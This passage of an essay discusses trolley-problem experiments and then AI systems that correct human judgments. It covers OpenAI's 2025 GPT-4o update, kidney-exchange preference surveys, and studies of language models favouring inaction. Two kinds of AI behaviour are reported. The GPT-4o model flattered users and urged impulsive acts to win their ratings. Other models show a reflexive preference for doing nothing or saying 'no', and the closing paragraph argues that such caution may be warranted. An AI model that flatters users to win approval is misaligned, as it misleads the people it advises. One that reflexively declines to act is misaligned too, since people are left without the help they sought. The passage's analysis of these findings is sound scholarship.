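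The comparison with the leg works because people agree on what a healthy leg does, but they agree less on what a healthy decision about saving looks like. Goldin and Reck suggest that a firm could give randomly chosen employees financial counseling to help them determine whether the plan fits their goals. Suppose one of the 37 would join if the counselor began by asking what he will live on at seventy, but would stay out if the counselor began by asking how he will pay this month's rent. In both cases he is well informed and has had time to think. Someone has to decide how the counselor should begin before anyone can say which choice reveals his real preference.

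## Trolley judgments and the charge of bias

Whether employees join a pension plan depends on the default, though hardly anyone thinks it should. Moral judgments also depend on details of the situation, but people disagree much more about which details should matter. The philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made two examples famous. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless a bystander hits a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the man, although each action kills one person and saves five.

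Lombrozo (2009) explains that the two main families of moral theory treat this pattern differently. Consequentialists judge actions by their results, so they should approve of both. Deontologists judge actions by rules, rights and duties, and can appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which permits someone to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a greater good, but not as a means to it. The death on the side track is a side effect, since the five would live even if that track were empty. The man on the bridge dies as a means, because his body stops the trolley.

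### Hands, a pole or a trap door

In *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), the psychologist Joshua Greene, with Cushman and other colleagues, tested which features of the footbridge case people respond to. They recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each of them one of four versions. In every version, a bystander called Joe is too light to stop the trolley himself, but he can use a workman wearing a heavy backpack to stop it. The approval rates below come from Greene's *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (2010), which he describes as a work in progress.

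| How the workman falls | Respondents | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Joe pushes him with his hands | 154 | 31% |
| Joe pushes him with a pole | 72 | 33% |
| Joe stands next to him and opens a trap door with a switch | 160 | 59% |
| Joe opens the trap door with a switch somewhere else | 82 | 63% |

Using a pole removes physical contact, and moving the switch away removes closeness. Neither change significantly affected the approval rate, but replacing the pole with a switch nearly doubled it. Greene and colleagues call the factor behind this increase "personal force", which is present when the agent's muscles generate the force that strikes the victim.

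People might have disapproved of pushing because they doubted it would work. To check this, the researchers excluded anyone who couldn't suspend disbelief, and asked the others how likely it was that Joe's action would turn out as described, better, or worse in real life. Those who expected a worse outcome found the action less acceptable, but the effect of personal force remained after the researchers adjusted for these expectations. A second experiment used a speedboat that can reach five drowning swimmers only if it loses a passenger who can't swim. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), people gave an average of 2.28 to pushing him out by hand, 2.33 to pushing him with an oar, and 3.3 to accelerating so that he tumbled off the back.

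Personal force seems to matter only when the harm is intended. In one version of a later experiment, Joe has to run across a narrow bridge to reach a switch and knocks a man to his death on the way. In another, he deliberately pushes the man aside. People rated the push as less acceptable than the collision, although Joe uses personal force in both. They rated the collision about the same as two cases without personal force. In one of those, the side track loops back toward the five, so the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the loop. In the other, a weight behind him stops it. People rated these two cases about the same even though the doctrine of double effect distinguishes them. A reanalysis of 19 older dilemmas also found that personal force mattered only for intended harms, but this time intention had some effect even without personal force.

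Each person in the four-way comparison saw only one version. Suppose that the groups were alike, and that nobody would approve of using the pole but object to using the nearby switch. Then out of every 100 people, 33 would approve of both, 41 would object to both, and 26 would object only to the pole. Personal force can't be the whole reason people object to stopping the trolley with a man's body, since 41% object even to the nearby switch, which doesn't involve it.

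### The argument for discounting the judgment

Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer have used findings of this kind against deontology. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, sets out their best argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. The emotional process that leads people to condemn the push responds to how personal a harm is.
2. How personal a harm is makes no moral difference.
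3. So this process responds to a morally irrelevant factor.
4. So deontological judgments, unlike consequentialist ones, deserve no weight.

Greene accepts this as a fair statement of his argument, but he would weaken the last step. He claims only that the findings cast doubt on the reliability of deontological judgments, not consequentialist ones.

The first step draws on Greene's dual-process theory, in which automatic emotional responses produce the typical deontological judgments and deliberate reasoning produces the typical consequentialist ones. Greene's evidence includes the finding that patients with damage to brain regions involved in emotion are more willing to sacrifice one person for five. So are people who have just taken a test of tricky math problems, which teaches them to distrust their first answer. Greene concedes that the response times in his first brain-imaging study,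 from 2001, do not support the theory, though he says a better-designed experiment in 2008 does.

None of this evidence bears on step 2, which is where the label "error" comes from. Singer defends that step by saying it doesn't matter whether someone kills by a method that is a million years old or one that is only two hundred years old. Berker notes that Greene and Singer both admit this is a moral intuition, not an experimental result.

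### Three ways to divide the same judgments

Suppose a woman approves of hitting the switch but condemns the push. As with the smoker, one can treat her verdicts as a policy and try to decompose it into a reward function, which contains whatever matters morally to her, and a planner, which contains whatever distorts her verdicts.

| What matters to her | Hitting the switch | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
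| How many people die, and nothing else | She is right to approve | She condemns it by mistake, out of an aversion to pushing people |
| How many people die, and that nobody uses a person as a means | She is right to approve | She is right to condemn it |
| That nobody kills one person to save others from dying | She approves by mistake, because hitting a switch doesn't feel like killing | She is right to condemn it |

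Greene and Singer favor the first division, and the second is the traditional defense of common opinion. The third is less familiar, but Thomson, who gave the trolley problem its name, came to hold a view of this kind. Berker reports that in *Turning the Trolley* (2008) she argued that the trolley's driver may turn it but a bystander may not. One possible reason is that a driver who does nothing kills five people with the trolley, while a bystander who does nothing only lets them die. On Thomson's later view, hitting the switch and pushing the man are both wrong, so philosophers were mistaken to look for a reason why only pushing is wrong.

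More verdicts from the same woman would not show which of the three divisions is correct. Suppose she also approves of the trap door. An advocate of the first division will say that the trap door doesn't trigger her aversion to pushing. An advocate of the third will count her approval as a second mistake of the same kind as the first. The second division needs an amendment, because the man who falls through the trap door is also a means of stopping the trolley. Its advocate could say that she made a mistake about the trap door, or that she only objects to using a person by physical force. If she condemns the trap door instead, the second and third divisions fit without changes, and the first fits if her aversion is extended to all deliberate harm. This is what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

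The amended constraint looks odd, but it is no more complicated than many rules that people accept, such as the rule that a promise binds when made over the phone but not when made in a play. Greene and colleagues joke that defenders of double effect would have to marry it to "a normatively ugly bride: the doctrine of personal force". The doctrine looks ugly because hardly anyone can see why muscular force should matter, so the objection again relies on the moral premise that it doesn't.

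### Berker's dilemma

Berker argues that Greene and Singer either draw a poor inference about right and wrong directly from facts about the brain, or rely on a moral intuition about which features matter, in which case the facts about the brain add nothing to their argument.

One poor inference is that a judgment is unreliable because it is emotional, which assumes that emotions mislead people about morality. Another is that a judgment is unreliable because of its evolutionary origin. Singer and Greene suggest that people react strongly to hitting and pushing because these were the only forms of violence their ancestors knew. Berker replies that the tendency to weigh consequences presumably evolved too, directly or indirectly, so an evolutionary origin can't be a reason to distrust only judgments based on those strong reactions.

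The four-step argument avoids these inferences, but Berker points out that it is just as plausible without the word "emotional". Without that word, nothing in the argument concerns the brain, and it depends only on which features of a case the judgments respond to and whether those features matter.

Berker imagines the most favorable result for neuroscience to show how little a brain scan could add. Scientists find that a brain region active whenever people commit an obvious logical fallacy is also active whenever they have a certain moral intuition. If the intuition were that killing infants is wrong, nobody would give it up because of this finding. People would give up an intuition if they discovered that it rests on the same confusion as the fallacy, but the confusion would be their reason for doing so, and the scan would only have been a hint about where to look. Berker is happy for neuroscience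 to provide such hints.

He also thinks that the first two steps are hard to defend together. "Up close and personal" sounds irrelevant, but it is too vague to test. In his early work, Greene made it more precise by asking whether someone creates a new threat that does serious bodily harm to another person, which is not obviously irrelevant. The more accurately researchers describe what people respond to, the more it may look like something people should respond to.

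Finally, Berker argues that either side can accuse the other of bias, because ignoring a morally relevant feature is as much an error as responding to an irrelevant one. A deontologist may think that people who approve of pushing the man off the bridge overlook something important, for instance that he is a separate person and not a container for well-being.

### What a modest premise can establish

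Greene agrees that no moral conclusion follows from science alone, but he holds that science can still contribute to an argument that also needs a moral premise. For example, research has found that a defendant's race affects jury decisions in capital cases. Together with the premise that race ought to be irrelevant, this implies that some of those decisions are unfair. Someone who already accepted the premise might have been certain that juries in her own state were fair, and the research would give her a reason to change her mind.

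Greene treats the trolley cases in the same way. Personal force strongly influences people's judgments about whether such actions are acceptable, but it is morally irrelevant, so the judgments are at least somewhat unreliable. The influence is surprising because people are often unaware of what their judgments depend on. The premise that personal force is morally irrelevant is modest, and Greene says that nearly everyone shares it, whatever their moral theory. Berker himself writes that no reasonable philosopher would think it matters whether someone does harm with bare hands or from a distance. The comparison between the pole and the nearby switch also answers part of Berker's complaint about vagueness, because it isolates a fairly precise factor.

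The premise may be a little less widely shared than this suggests. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, asked whether it is better, worse or the same to help several people by harming one in a personal, face-to-face way rather than a less personal one. Only about 60% of the philosophers, and a similar share of other academics, said "the same". Roughly a quarter of the philosophers thought the personal way better, and the rest thought it worse. Someone who harms a person face to face may seem to take more responsibility for it, so the question isn't quite about muscular force. But the answers suggest the premise is a more substantive assumption than it looks.

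Even if everyone accepted the premise, it would establish less than Greene and Singer want. It implies that the 26 people in 100 who condemn the pole and accept the trap door are wrong about one of them, but it doesn't imply which. They could become consistent by approving of the pole or by condemning the trap door. The assumption that defaults don't affect what employees want had the same limitation.

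Kumar and Campbell (2012), in *On the Normative Significance of Experimental Moral Psychology*, defend a more limited conclusion of this kind: if Greene's research is accurate, it undermines attempts to reconcile people's opposing judgments about trolley cases, but doesn't debunk deontology. Their argument relies on the principle that like cases should be treated alike, so someone who judges two cases differently because of an irrelevant difference can't keep both judgments. She can either approve of both actions, as consequentialists do, or condemn both, as Thomson does. The experiments seem to support no more than this, but the result is still significant because it rules out a combination of views that many people hold. It also depends on how much of the difference in judgments personal force explains, since someone who condemns the push purely because it uses a person as a means has nothing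 to reconcile.

Greene goes further and argues that the intuitive judgments are at fault, because consequentialist reasoning can't produce the effect of personal force. Consequentialists count deaths, and the number of deaths is the same in all four versions of the footbridge case. He adds that unreliable intuitions would be a bigger problem for deontologists than for consequentialists, because deontologists test their principles against intuitions about cases.

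The first of these points doesn't show that counting deaths is the right method. A jury that convicted every defendant would also be unaffected by race, but it would ignore the evidence too. Consequentialists and deontologists disagree about whether counting deaths ignores only distractions or also something like evidence. Berker's complaint about brain scans therefore extends to the dual-process theory. The experiments on personal force show an inconsistency whether or not people have two systems for moral judgment, and the existence of two systems doesn't settle which of the inconsistent judgments to give up.

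Greene's second point is stronger. If intuitions about cases turned out to depend on one irrelevant factor after another, deontologists would have little left to support their theories. He expects this to happen, and suspects that even the distinction between means and side effects is a by-product of how the brain represents actions. This is still a prediction, and each new factor would have to be judged irrelevant separately. Many deontologists would refuse to judge the distinction between means and side effects irrelevant.

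### Does the origin of a judgment matter at all?

Greene gives another example in which scientific findings seem to count directly against people's values. Two half-siblings meet as adults, fall in love, and make sure they can't have children. Many people feel their relationship is wrong. Greene sees no reason to give this feeling any weight if it evolved because children of close relatives often have genetic diseases, since this couple will have no children.

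The philosopher Micah Lott denies that the evolutionary explanation contributes anything. In *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science*, Lott (2016) accepts the example about juries, where the research only helps people apply a value they already hold. About incest, he argues that anyone who wonders whether to trust the feeling is asking for a reason to condemn these relationships, such as that they damage families or show a lack of respect. Wherever the feeling came from, the relationships are wrong if there is a good reason, and people should probably stop condemning them if there isn't.

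This is convincing for someone who has an independent argument, but less so for someone whose only evidence is that the relationship seems wrong. Lott gives such impressions no weight, but the justifications he mentions also have to rest on something, and eventually a person will probably say that damaging families just seems bad. If a strong and lasting impression of wrongness is some evidence, then learning that it would have arisen whether or not the relationship was wrong removes that evidence. But this reasoning also needs a normative premise, because someone who thinks incest is wrong in itself will think the evolved feeling happens to be correct.

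Lott also describes a later version of Greene's case for consequentialism, from 2014, which compares the mind to a camera. A camera's automatic settings work well for ordinary pictures, but unusual ones require manual mode. Similarly, automatic moral reactions are reliable only where trial and error has shaped them, whether in a person's own life, their culture or evolution. For unfamiliar problems, people should therefore rely less on these reactions and more on deliberate reasoning. Greene counts a problem as probably unfamiliar if it arises from recent cultural developments, or if people disagree about what to do without disagreeing about the facts. He thinks the trolley cases qualify.

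The moral premise here is more about how to think than about pushing someone, which makes it easier to accept. But a deontologist can reply that only the trolley is new, since people throughout history have faced the question of whether to kill an innocent person to benefit others. Whether two problems count as the same depends on which features matter, so the argument requires an answer to the question it was meant to avoid. Deliberate reasoning also has to start from some premise, and carefully calculating that five deaths are worse than one doesn't show that only the number of deaths matters.

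### The order of the cases

The order in which someone hears the cases is a much clearer example of an irrelevant factor. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found that order affected the moral judgments of professional philosophers about as much as those of other people. In their 2015 study, they tried to remove the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with other graduate degrees, and asked them to rate actions from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Each participant rated two cases in random order, the switch case and either a push off a footbridge or a drop through a trap door.

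| | Switch case first | Switch case second |
|---|---|---|
| Average badness of hitting the switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Gave the switch and the push the same rating | 24% | 45% |
| Gave the switch and the drop the same rating | 46% | 70% |

The philosophers were no less susceptible than the others. Among ethics specialists, 26% rated both actions the same when the switch case came first, and 56% when it came second. The shift was smaller among the other philosophers, from 42% to 52%, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half the participants to think about variants of each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long, but the order affected them just as much. It also affected philosophers no less if they said they had held a stable opinion about the trolley problem before the study. According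 to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, later research has confirmed these findings.

The order of cases may also affect which principles people accept. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after one order of cases and 46% after the other. The 2015 study did not reproduce this difference. In that study, 59% endorsed the doctrine when the switch case came first and 62% when it came second. If the earlier result was not due to chance, a philosopher who tests her principles against her judgments may be letting the order of the examples shape her theory.

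Consequentialists and deontologists can both accept the minimal assumption that order shouldn't matter. It is enough to show that something has gone wrong, but not which of the two answers is mistaken. An advocate of counting lives can say that people who see the push first carry their aversion over to the switch, which distorts their second answer. A follower of Thomson can say that the second answer is better because the push reminds people that hitting the switch also kills a man.

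Trusting the more stable judgment would not break the tie, because a strong bias can be as stable as a sound conviction. Ratings of the push changed only from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second, much less than ratings of the switch, and this would favor Thomson if stability were a reason to trust a judgment. But if Greene is right about the emotional source of the judgment about the push, we would expect it to be stable even if it were a bias.

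In another case from the same study, it is debatable whether people made an error at all. A disease will kill 800 people, and one program would save 200 of them for certain, while another has a one in four chance of saving everyone. When the researchers described the outcomes of this case and a similar one in terms of people saved, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble. When they described the same outcomes in terms of deaths, 79% did. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case they may be responding sensibly to different information. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, because people's answers to the same wording changed if they had already seen a case with the opposite wording. They leave open the possibility that some other reading might make the answers rational.

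### Mistakes about right and wrong

The trolley cases resemble inferring someone's preferences in several respects. The observer has a record of responses and can divide it into sound responses and errors in several ways that fit equally well. The observer then chooses between these divisions by relying on a claim about which features should matter. The strong claim needed cases like this, where people could agree completely about the verdicts and the effect of personal force and still disagree about who is mistaken.

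But the smoker makes a mistake only if his smoking conflicts with his own values. Someone who makes a moral judgment claims that it is correct, so the judgment can be wrong even if it agrees perfectly with that person's values. Suppose a juror convicts a man because of his race, and calmly endorses doing so after learning all the facts. A decomposition would assign the hostility to the juror's reward function and no bias to his planner. Most people would still say that his judgment about what the defendant deserves is mistaken.

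A critic could therefore fault the woman who condemns the push by showing that only the number of deaths matters, without showing that it is all she secretly cares about. For the same reason, finding out what she would think after calm reflection can't settle the question. It might for the smoker, if "what he values" simply means what he would choose in that state, but for her one would first have to hold that moral correctness is also a matter of what people would accept on reflection. The critic can, however, use evidence that would be irrelevant to the smoker's tastes. If two people disagree about whether to push the man, at least one of them is wrong, so each has some reason to consider the other's arguments, whereas a smoker doesn't have to reconsider his liking for cigarettes because a neighbor dislikes them.

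This difference also limits how much the trolley cases can support the strong claim about preferences. Greene, Singer and Berker all agree, unsurprisingly, that criticizing a moral judgment requires a moral premise. Someone could accept this and still think that whether the smoker is failing by his own standards is a question for psychology.

Some philosophers think there are no moral truths beyond people's own standards. On their view, the two kinds of mistake are the same. A woman who condemns the pole but accepts the trap door would be mistaken only if she herself thinks personal force shouldn't matter, and she would decide which verdict to give up.

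## AI systems that correct people's moral judgments

A philosopher who thinks a moral judgment is biased has to persuade the people who make it, whereas a company that builds an AI system can train the system to disregard it. Developers have already trained systems to disregard users' approval of flattering answers. Researchers have considered similar corrections to the public's choices between kidney patients, and to a preference for doing nothing in moral dilemmas. Each of these corrections rests on more contentious assumptions than the one before.

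### Approval of flattering answers

After a language model learns to predict text, its developers usually train it further on ratings of its answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company has the model answer prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave.

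In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another reward signal. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

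In a made-up example, a user asks about a weak business plan. The main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total score, the candid answer gets 0.72 and the flattering one 0.58, so training favors the candid answer. If the same ratings make up 50%, the scores are 0.60 and 0.70, and training favors the flattering one.

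Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the update, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and pointed out that the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the update clearly went against the company's own stated approach.

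OpenAI assumed that users value good advice and that a liking for agreement distorts their ratings. But one could also say that users value encouragement and that their ratings reported this accurately. Both divisions fit the thumbs-up. The Model Spec favors the first, but it records what OpenAI wants from its models, which is not the same as what users value. (Users' reactions after the release were also part of the evidence that changed the company's mind, so it wasn't simply overruling them.)

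Calling the approval an error is easy when someone can check the answer. Suppose a woman asks a model whether her household budget adds up. The budget counts her salary twice, but the model praises it, and she gives the answer a thumbs-up. When the bank rejects a payment, she finds the mistake and wishes she could take back the rating. Like the man who walked to the closed noodle shop, she had a false belief, and hardly anyone would doubt that she wanted to know the truth.

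Suppose a man's dog has died, and he asks whether he should have gone to the vet sooner. The dog would probably have lived if he had gone a week earlier, but the model tells him that nobody could have known, and he is grateful. His approval also rests on a false belief, but it isn't clear that he wants anyone to correct it. To find out whether he would still approve if he knew the truth, we would have to tell him, which may be what he didn't want to hear. What he said afterwards would be as hard to interpret as the smoker's stated regret. Whether we call his approval a mistake or a correct rating depends on whether we think honesty or comfort matters more when someone is grieving.

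The definition of sycophancy doesn't help here. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as ones that may "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" to look better without being better. By this definition, the answer about the dog was sycophantic only if the man's gratitude was a quirk, and people disagree about whether it was.

In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI instead said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone might enjoy flattery today and be tired of it in a month. Preferring the later reaction means choosing between a person's judgments at two times, like choosing between Alice's ranking of the restaurants when she set out and her ranking at the donut counter. The choice is easier to defend if the flattery causes harm in the meantime, for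 instance by encouraging a man to quit his job in a rage. OpenAI mentioned mental health and emotional over-reliance among its concerns.

The company has since committed to blocking a release over testers' negative impressions, even when users' ratings look good. It describes these testers as experienced model designers who have absorbed the Model Spec but also rely on judgment and taste. I think the commitment is probably an improvement, since the testers noticed something the ratings didn't show. But when the two groups disagree, the designers' taste can count for more than the users' approval.

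### Choosing between kidney patients

Many patients who need a kidney have a relative who would donate one but isn't a medical match. In a kidney exchange, these patient-donor pairs trade donors, and an algorithm looks for the trades that give the most patients a transplant. Sometimes two sets of trades help equally many patients, and nobody can look up which patients should get the kidneys. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tested a way to let the public break such ties.

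They first asked 100 people online to name four patient characteristics that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to, then sorted the answers into categories.

| Characteristic | Ought to count | Ought not to count | Used in the next survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 | Yes |
| Health problems people can influence, such as through drinking | 53 | 5 | Yes |
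| Other health problems | 44 | 9 | Yes |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 | No |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 | No |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 | No |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 | No |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 | No |

A second group of 289 people then chose between imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had consumed one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. Everyone judged all 28 possible pairs of these eight patients. People chose the otherwise healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94.0% of his comparisons, and the 70-year-old with the opposite drinking and health history in 6.4%.

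Freedman and colleagues turned these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from match results. If two patients have scores *p* and *q*, the model predicts that a respondent chooses the first with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*). For example, an otherwise healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily scored 0.103, and an otherwise healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank scored 0.070. The model therefore predicts that about 60% of respondents (0.103/0.173) would choose the younger patient.

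The algorithm uses the scores only to choose between sets of trades that help the same number of patients. In simulations, it found matches for about 62% of pairs, as many as the standard algorithm. But it matched patients with the most popular profile nearly twice as often as those with the least popular one. Freedman and colleagues presented this as a demonstration and advised against using their scores in a real exchange.

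Such choices may contain mistakes. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who worked on the study, and Joshua August Skorburg have proposed correcting them for ignorance, confusion and partiality. Each correction requires someone to decide what counts as the defect.

Ignorance is again the easiest to correct. Suppose a respondent passes over the patient with skin cancer because she assumes he will soon die, then changes her mind when a doctor explains that his prognosis is good. Freedman and colleagues recommend giving whoever sets the priorities access to this kind of expert advice. Someone still has to decide which facts she needs, even though nothing has to be withheld from her. If the doctor adds that a kidney would probably give the younger patient more years of life, she may put more weight on age. If he adds that drinking problems often run in families, she may put less weight on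 drinking. Both facts are true, and medical training doesn't determine how much time to spend on each.

Freedman and colleagues corrected for partiality by not giving the imaginary patients a race, so the algorithm couldn't learn to use it. They did this because most people in the first survey did not consider race an acceptable basis for priority. The justification is that people often have racial and gender biases that they reject and wouldn't want a machine to copy. Leaving out race corrects these people's judgments by their own standards, but it overrides anyone who endorses racial preferences. Overriding them requires the moral premise that race is irrelevant, though nearly everyone would welcome the result. Greene used the same premise about juries.

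The method withheld much more than race, though. Freedman and colleagues kept only characteristics that more people wanted to include than to exclude. All eight in the table passed this test, but the researchers then dropped the last five because far fewer people had mentioned them, so someone who thinks a mother of small children should come first had no way to express that view. The cut-off favored characteristics that came to mind easily, such as age, which the instructions had given as an example. The researchers kept age even though ten people objected to using it, and dropped attitude, which nobody objected to using.

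The preference for younger patients could itself be a case of partiality. The respondents in the second survey had an average age of 37, and they strongly preferred patients of 30 to patients of 70. Their choices could reflect a value, giving a kidney to someone with more life ahead, or a bias toward people like themselves. The algorithm treats their preference for the young as a value but would have treated a racial preference as a bias. This difference comes from the first survey and the researchers' cut-off, not from the 8,092 choices.

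### Answers that change from week to week

Confusion is harder to recognize than ignorance. One possible sign of confusion is answering the same question differently on different days. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes two experiments, with 30 and 82 people, who judged kidney cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Some cases were repeated in every session. In a larger follow-up study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues analyzed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons each. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their characteristics reordered each time.

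On average, people changed their answers to a repeated comparison between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were less consistent when there were more trade-offs between the patients and when they took more characteristics into account. They were also slightly less consistent when they took longer to answer, which suggests that giving people more time may not reduce their confusion.

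Keswani and colleagues want an AI system to follow "legitimate" changes of mind and ignore changes caused by tiredness, inattention or bias. But they found that people's choices often don't reveal which kind of change has occurred. In one large group, people relied on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. Suppose a woman weighs five characteristics in the first session and gives the kidney to the patient who has waited longest. By the fifth session, she considers only whether the patients have children, and chooses the other patient. The system should follow her first answer if she grew tired and took a shortcut, but her last if practice taught her what she cares about most.

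Interviews can provide some of the missing information. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some participants changed their minds about a characteristic while explaining their reasoning aloud. Two changed their minds about dependents as soon as the interviewer asked for their reasons. This looks more like reflection than fatigue. But suppose the woman with the shortcut explains that she got tired of comparing everything and realized that only the children matter. We would know what happened in her mind, and could still disagree about whether her last answer deserves more weight than her first.

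In practice, whoever trains the system makes this decision. When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's answers, the average error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable by both of the study's measures than for people who were stable by both. A developer could lower the overall error rate by dropping the unstable people as noisy. But those people tended to use more characteristics in their judgments, so the system would give less of a say to people who find the moral choice complicated.

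The choice of characteristics has also changed. In a later study, Keswani and colleagues described patients who differed in eight ways, including child dependents, past violent crimes, obesity and how many hours they could work after the transplant. The first three-characteristic survey had left out dependents and criminal record. The later study left out age, which had been the most popular characteristic, but included how many years of life a patient would gain. Respondents who think that the old have had their turn could therefore express that view only indirectly, whereas the first study had let them do so directly.

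### Language models that prefer to do nothing

People tend to judge harm caused by an action more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. Psychologists call this omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that it was stronger in language models than in people. A developer who trains it out of a model is also correcting a judgment that many people make and some moral theories defend.

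In the first of four studies, Cheung and colleagues compared 285 Americans with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*) on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people in the nine dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the other 13, which set the benefits of an action against a moral rule, the models usually favored inaction, more strongly than the people did. A second study, with 474 people, found the same preference for inaction, and most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. A third, with 491 people, found both tendencies in everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

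A tendency to answer "no" is easy to confuse with a tendency to favor doing nothing. Suppose your roommate needs help while you have an important call. The table shows what a model would advise if it always followed one tendency or the other.

| Situation | Question | Always says no | Always prefers doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are on the call | Do you leave it to help? | No, so you stay on the call | No, so you stay on the call |
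| You are on the call | Do you stay on it? | No, so you help | Yes, so you stay on the call |
| You are with your roommate | Do you leave for the call? | No, so you help | No, so you help |
| You are with your roommate | Do you stay to help? | No, so you take the call | Yes, so you help |

A model that always says no gives opposite advice about the same choice when you reverse the question. A model that prefers doing nothing gives the same advice however you ask, but its advice depends on where you are when your roommate needs you, because that determines whether helping requires you to act.

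Cheung and colleagues compared people's answers to moral dilemmas with those of four language models. Reversing the question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. In dilemmas about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were.

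Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers were highly sensitive even to whether the options were called "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". Hardly anyone would defend this sensitivity to wording, and correcting it requires only the assumption that such labels don't matter. But when the two sets of labels produce different answers, that assumption doesn't determine which answer to keep, as with the order of the trolley cases.

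*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the preference for inaction with pairs of cases in which doing nothing leads to opposite results. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is lying on the road in pain, and a friend at the scene knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend will kill the deer only if the driver tells him to. In the second, he will kill it unless the driver stops him. Someone who thinks the deer should die will tell the friend to go ahead in the first version and won't stop him in the second. If a model recommends that the driver do nothing in both versions, Lee and colleagues count that as omission bias.

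They used 218 such pairs, chosen because language models playing different moral philosophers disagreed about them. Eight models recommended doing nothing both times in 6.3% to 55.0% of the pairs. In the three families where Lee and colleagues could compare sizes, the larger model did so less often. For Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49.1% to 11.0%. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it also recommended acting both times in 22.7% of the pairs, more than any other model. One weakness of the test is that a model that merely tends to say no would get a high score for omission bias, because "no" always means doing nothing, as in the first and third rows of the table.

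Even without that problem, it is debatable whether recommending inaction twice is an error. The driver may think it wrong to order a killing but not wrong to let one happen. Or he may think the decision belongs to the friend, who knows how to do it, and refuse to direct him either way. Both views lead to "no" in both versions, and neither is confused. Lee and colleagues say their measure doesn't imply that action or inaction is morally superior. Yet when they chose the cases, they assumed that anyone who consistently applies a moral theory will favor the same outcome in both versions, and they applied this assumption even to the model that played a follower of Kant. A moral theory that distinguishes doing harm from allowing it can be consistent and still favor different outcomes, because its verdicts depend on what the agent does as well as on the outcome.

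Lee and colleagues also describe a case where favoring inaction looks clearly mistaken. A model advises a patient to go ahead with surgery that is already scheduled, but not to schedule the same surgery if it isn't, even though the medical facts are supposed to be the same. If they are, few people would defend this advice. Outside a test, however, someone presumably had a reason to schedule the operation, so a patient who leaves it in place may be following good advice.

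The source of the models' preference also affects whether they should correct people or people should correct them. In their last study, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot had both biases, while the original version and one trained on data from psychology experiments did not. They conclude that the biases probably come from training models to behave as companies and users think a good chatbot should. This evidence comes from one family of models, but it suggests that training models to behave in ways people approve of can produce a preference for inaction, just as it can produce flattery.

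A developer might reply that this isn't a bias. A chatbot knows little about the person it is advising and won't suffer the consequences, so perhaps it should be slower than a friend to recommend drastic action. On this view, the training correctly captured what people want from a chatbot, and Cheung and colleagues were wrong to judge its advice by the standard for someone facing the dilemma.

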